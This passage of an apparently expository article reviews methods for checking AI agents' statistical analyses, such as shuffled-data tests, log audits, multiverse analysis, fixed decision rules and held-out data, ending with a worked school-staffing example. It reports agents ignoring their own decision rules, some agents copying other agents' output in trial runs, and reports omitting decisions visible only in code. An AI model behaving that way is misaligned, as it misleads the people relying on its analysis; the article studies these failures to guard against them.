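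The study used one agent and one way of making null data, and the models may have seen the published datasets in training. The checks also test only whether the data support a "yes" answer, so failing them does not show that there is no relationship. In the data on affairs, for example, the relationship ran in the opposite direction to the one asked about.

### Asking an agent how confident it is

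Asking an agent how stable its conclusion is would take much less computing than repeating the analysis many times. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this approach by giving a second agent, running the same model, the code and conclusion from each run. This agent estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. They then compared its estimate with the share of the other runs that actually gave one.

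The correlation between the estimates and the true figures was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data (1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is no relationship). Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the true figure. The estimates were less informative on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

Newer models may judge this better. But the second agent saw only one analysis and could not run others, so it had little evidence of how much the answer would vary. Repeating the analysis even five times would provide some of that evidence.

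### Auditing the code and logs as well as the report

Shuffling shows how an agent behaves in general, but to find out what it did in a particular run, somebody has to look at that run. Luo and colleagues measured how much it helps an auditor to see more than the finished paper. For each of four kinds of failure, they prepared 200 research projects from the two AI scientist systems they had tested. Half of each set contained the failure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model that is now well out of date.

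| Failure | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting only favourable measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when it had only the paper. It improved most at finding leakage, which is often visible in the lines of code that divide the data. The result may overstate how easy real leakage is to find, because the researchers inserted the leakage by hand and edited the logs to match.

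Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one analysis in ten contained a failure, fewer than one in four of its warnings would be correct. Such an audit is therefore better for deciding which analyses a person should examine than for rejecting them automatically. It also has difficulty with choices that are reasonable but can change the result, many of which Bertran and colleagues' auditor passed.

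A written report is a poor substitute for the code because it leaves out a lot. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) compared code with reports in *ForkSCOPE*, using 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the red-card data. They could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the code from the AI reports, and about 53% from the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code.

### Reporting many specifications

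A **multiverse analysis** runs many defensible specifications and reports all the results instead of one. It can expose a conclusion that depends on a single choice, even if every step in the original analysis was sound.

Multiverse analysis has critics, including one of the people who named it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) consider it useful for criticising a study and for thinking about what the researchers could have done differently, but they are much more doubtful about using it to decide what is true.

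One problem is that somebody has to choose which specifications to include. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of two research teams that used the same three datasets to study digital technology and teenagers' well-being. The first team ran a large set of specifications and concluded that any association was small. The second disagreed with some of those choices, ran its own large set, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

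The specifications may also answer different questions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a multiverse with 3.6 billion combinations of choices. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg criticised it, arguing that most of these combinations were inferior. Rohrer and colleagues recount that many of its models were no longer justified once Auspurg had chosen a clear estimand, and that those models had produced much of the variation in results.

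Readers may also take the most common result for the most likely one. Hall and colleagues called this an "illusion of probability" in a 2022 survey of multiverse reports, which Rohrer and colleagues cite. Suppose that age is a confounder and only two of the 20 specifications in a multiverse adjust for it. If the adjustment removes the effect, 90% of the specifications will still show one, but only because they fail to adjust for age.

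The usual reply to such doubts is that agents have made multiverse analysis cheap. Bertran and colleagues argue that agents can make it routine, and that a multiverse should accompany any analysis produced by AI. Gao and Xiao re-examined ten published papers at a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. Most researchers can afford this, but the low cost does not settle which specifications belong in the multiverse. The method may also give readers more to interpret. Balaji and colleagues warn that the bottleneck moves from producing analyses to making sense of them.

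Gao and Xiao's procedure deals with part of the problem by having one agent list the options and another rate each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate. This makes it harder to include or exclude options because of their results. The second agent rated 281 of the 1,857 options invalid and 624 questionable. But when a different model repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers.

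The share of specifications that support a conclusion is a poor measure of whether it is true. In one of the ten papers, the conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications (47%), but 90 of those 91 failed a placebo test because they also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it.

A low share of supporting specifications can also mislead. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) applied a similar procedure to 324 papers, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. For papers that had claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of specifications kept that direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. Some of the shortfall may reflect the data rather than fragile claims, because the agents had to use substitute data for 77 papers. Gao and Xiao also caution that a true effect can lose significance in specifications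 that add noise or measure something slightly different.

A multiverse analysis is most useful for finding which choice matters. In 16% of the finance claims, the result depended on a single choice. An expert can then concentrate on that choice instead of counting specifications.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A decision rule written before the analysis prevents an agent from adjusting its standard of evidence to fit the estimates. It addresses the problem Alizadeh and colleagues found, in which Claude Code's verdicts changed dramatically while its estimates hardly moved. The rule should specify which estimate counts, how large an effect matters, and which results would be inconclusive. Preregistering the plan makes it harder to change unnoticed, because readers can compare the dated copy with the final report.

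Writing the rule takes little computing time, but whoever writes it needs to understand the decision well enough to say what evidence would change it. Somebody also has to apply the rule, since Alizadeh and colleagues' agents often ignored their own rules. If the rule is precise, a few lines of code can compare the estimate with it, so the agent doesn't have to write the verdict.

A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one, and experts may disagree about which is best. Gao and Xiao had their agents choose the significance test for each paper before producing any estimates, so the choice was not based on the results. For one paper, in which the treatment was assigned at random, the agents chose a test that redraws the random assignment many times, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. A second model chose the test the paper had used, and the conclusion held in 38% of its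 specifications.

Sometimes there is a good reason to change the plan. For another paper, the agents compared the estimated effect of a policy with estimates for 172 false dates, when nothing had happened. A reviewing agent noticed that many of the false dates were so close to the real one that the policy affected the comparison. After the agents moved the false dates further away, the p-values for the whole set of specifications fell from about 0.1 to below 0.05. The correction was sensible, but it favoured the paper's conclusion, so Gao and Xiao were right to report both versions.

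### Keeping some data untouched

Testing on data the agent did not use in its search can expose chance patterns in estimates as well as in predictions. For example, an agent can explore half of a dataset and choose one specification, which someone then runs once on the other half.

Testing on only half the cases makes estimates less precise, with standard errors about 1.4 times (√2) as large. A test that would detect a real effect 80% of the time with all the data would detect it only about 51% of the time with half. For a small dataset, that loss may be too great, and fixing the specification in advance may be better protection.

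The untouched data must also be somewhere the agent cannot reach. In trial runs for the SPY study, some agents found and copied other agents' output before Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another. Storing a file on another computer protects it better than telling the agent not to open it.

A second sample from the same source will have the same confounders, miscoded values and late diagnoses as the first, so the results these problems produce will replicate very well on data the analysis hasn't used.

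### Disclosing the prompts and every run

Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the exact prompts they gave an agent, in the same way as code and data. If a prompt told the agent to look for favourable results, publishing it would reveal this, though the report might not. A list of all runs would also show if a user ran the analysis 40 times and kept the best result.

Saving the prompts and logs takes almost no time, although someone may have to remove confidential information from them. Reading them takes much longer. The software should log each run automatically, because it is hard to guarantee a complete record if the user decides what to include.

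Disclosing a choice does not correct it, but it lets readers question it. For example, a reader who sees that an agent clustered its standard errors by school can ask whether that was right, even without knowing the answer. Gao and Xiao found that the finance papers did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents rated as most threatening to the papers' claims.

### The checks applied to one small analysis

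Suppose an education office has records for 800 schools and wants to know whether to hire more teachers. It plans to ask an agent whether schools with fewer pupils per teacher have better test scores.

Before the agent starts, somebody at the office has to decide what the analysis should estimate. The office wants to know how hiring more teachers would affect scores, not just whether small classes and good scores occur together. Schools in poor areas tend to have larger classes and also lower scores for other reasons, so the estimand is the difference in scores between schools with smaller and larger classes but similar levels of poverty.

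The office also decides that the benefit would justify the cost if scores rose by at least 1 point for each one-pupil reduction in the number of pupils per teacher. It will hire if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1, not hire if the whole interval is below 1, and otherwise treat the result as inconclusive.

The office sets aside 400 schools at random in a file that the agent cannot open. The agent explores the other 400 and writes a script, which the office then runs on the schools it set aside. The table shows invented results.

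| Check | Result | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs on real data and ten on shuffled data | The answers average 74 and 15, with almost no overlap | Whether the link reflects class size or something else |
| Audit of the code and logs | The script drops 31 schools that have no poverty figure, and the report does not mention this | Why the figures are missing and whether those schools are different |
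| Eight specifications | Gains of 0.7 to 0.9 points with adjustment for poverty, and 1.8 to 2.2 without | Whether poverty is a confounder |
| Script run on the untouched schools | A gain of 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.58 | Whether these schools resemble those where the office would hire |
| Decision rule | Inconclusive | Whether to collect better evidence |
| Record of prompts and runs | One of three earlier prompts mentioned that the office hoped to hire | Whether that prompt influenced the script |

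Without the adjustment for poverty, the estimate on the untouched schools would have been 2.0 points, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.98, and the office would have gone ahead with hiring. That analysis would also have passed the shuffled-data check, and the untouched schools would have seemed to confirm it. The eight specifications show that the adjustment matters, but someone has to know how poverty affects schools to decide which four to believe.

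The adjusted estimate is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.046), so an agent without a decision rule might have reported that smaller classes improve scores. Using all 800 schools would have narrowed the interval to about 0.25 to 1.35, which is still inconclusive. To get a clearer answer, the office could randomly assign extra teachers to some schools and compare those schools' later scores with the other schools'.
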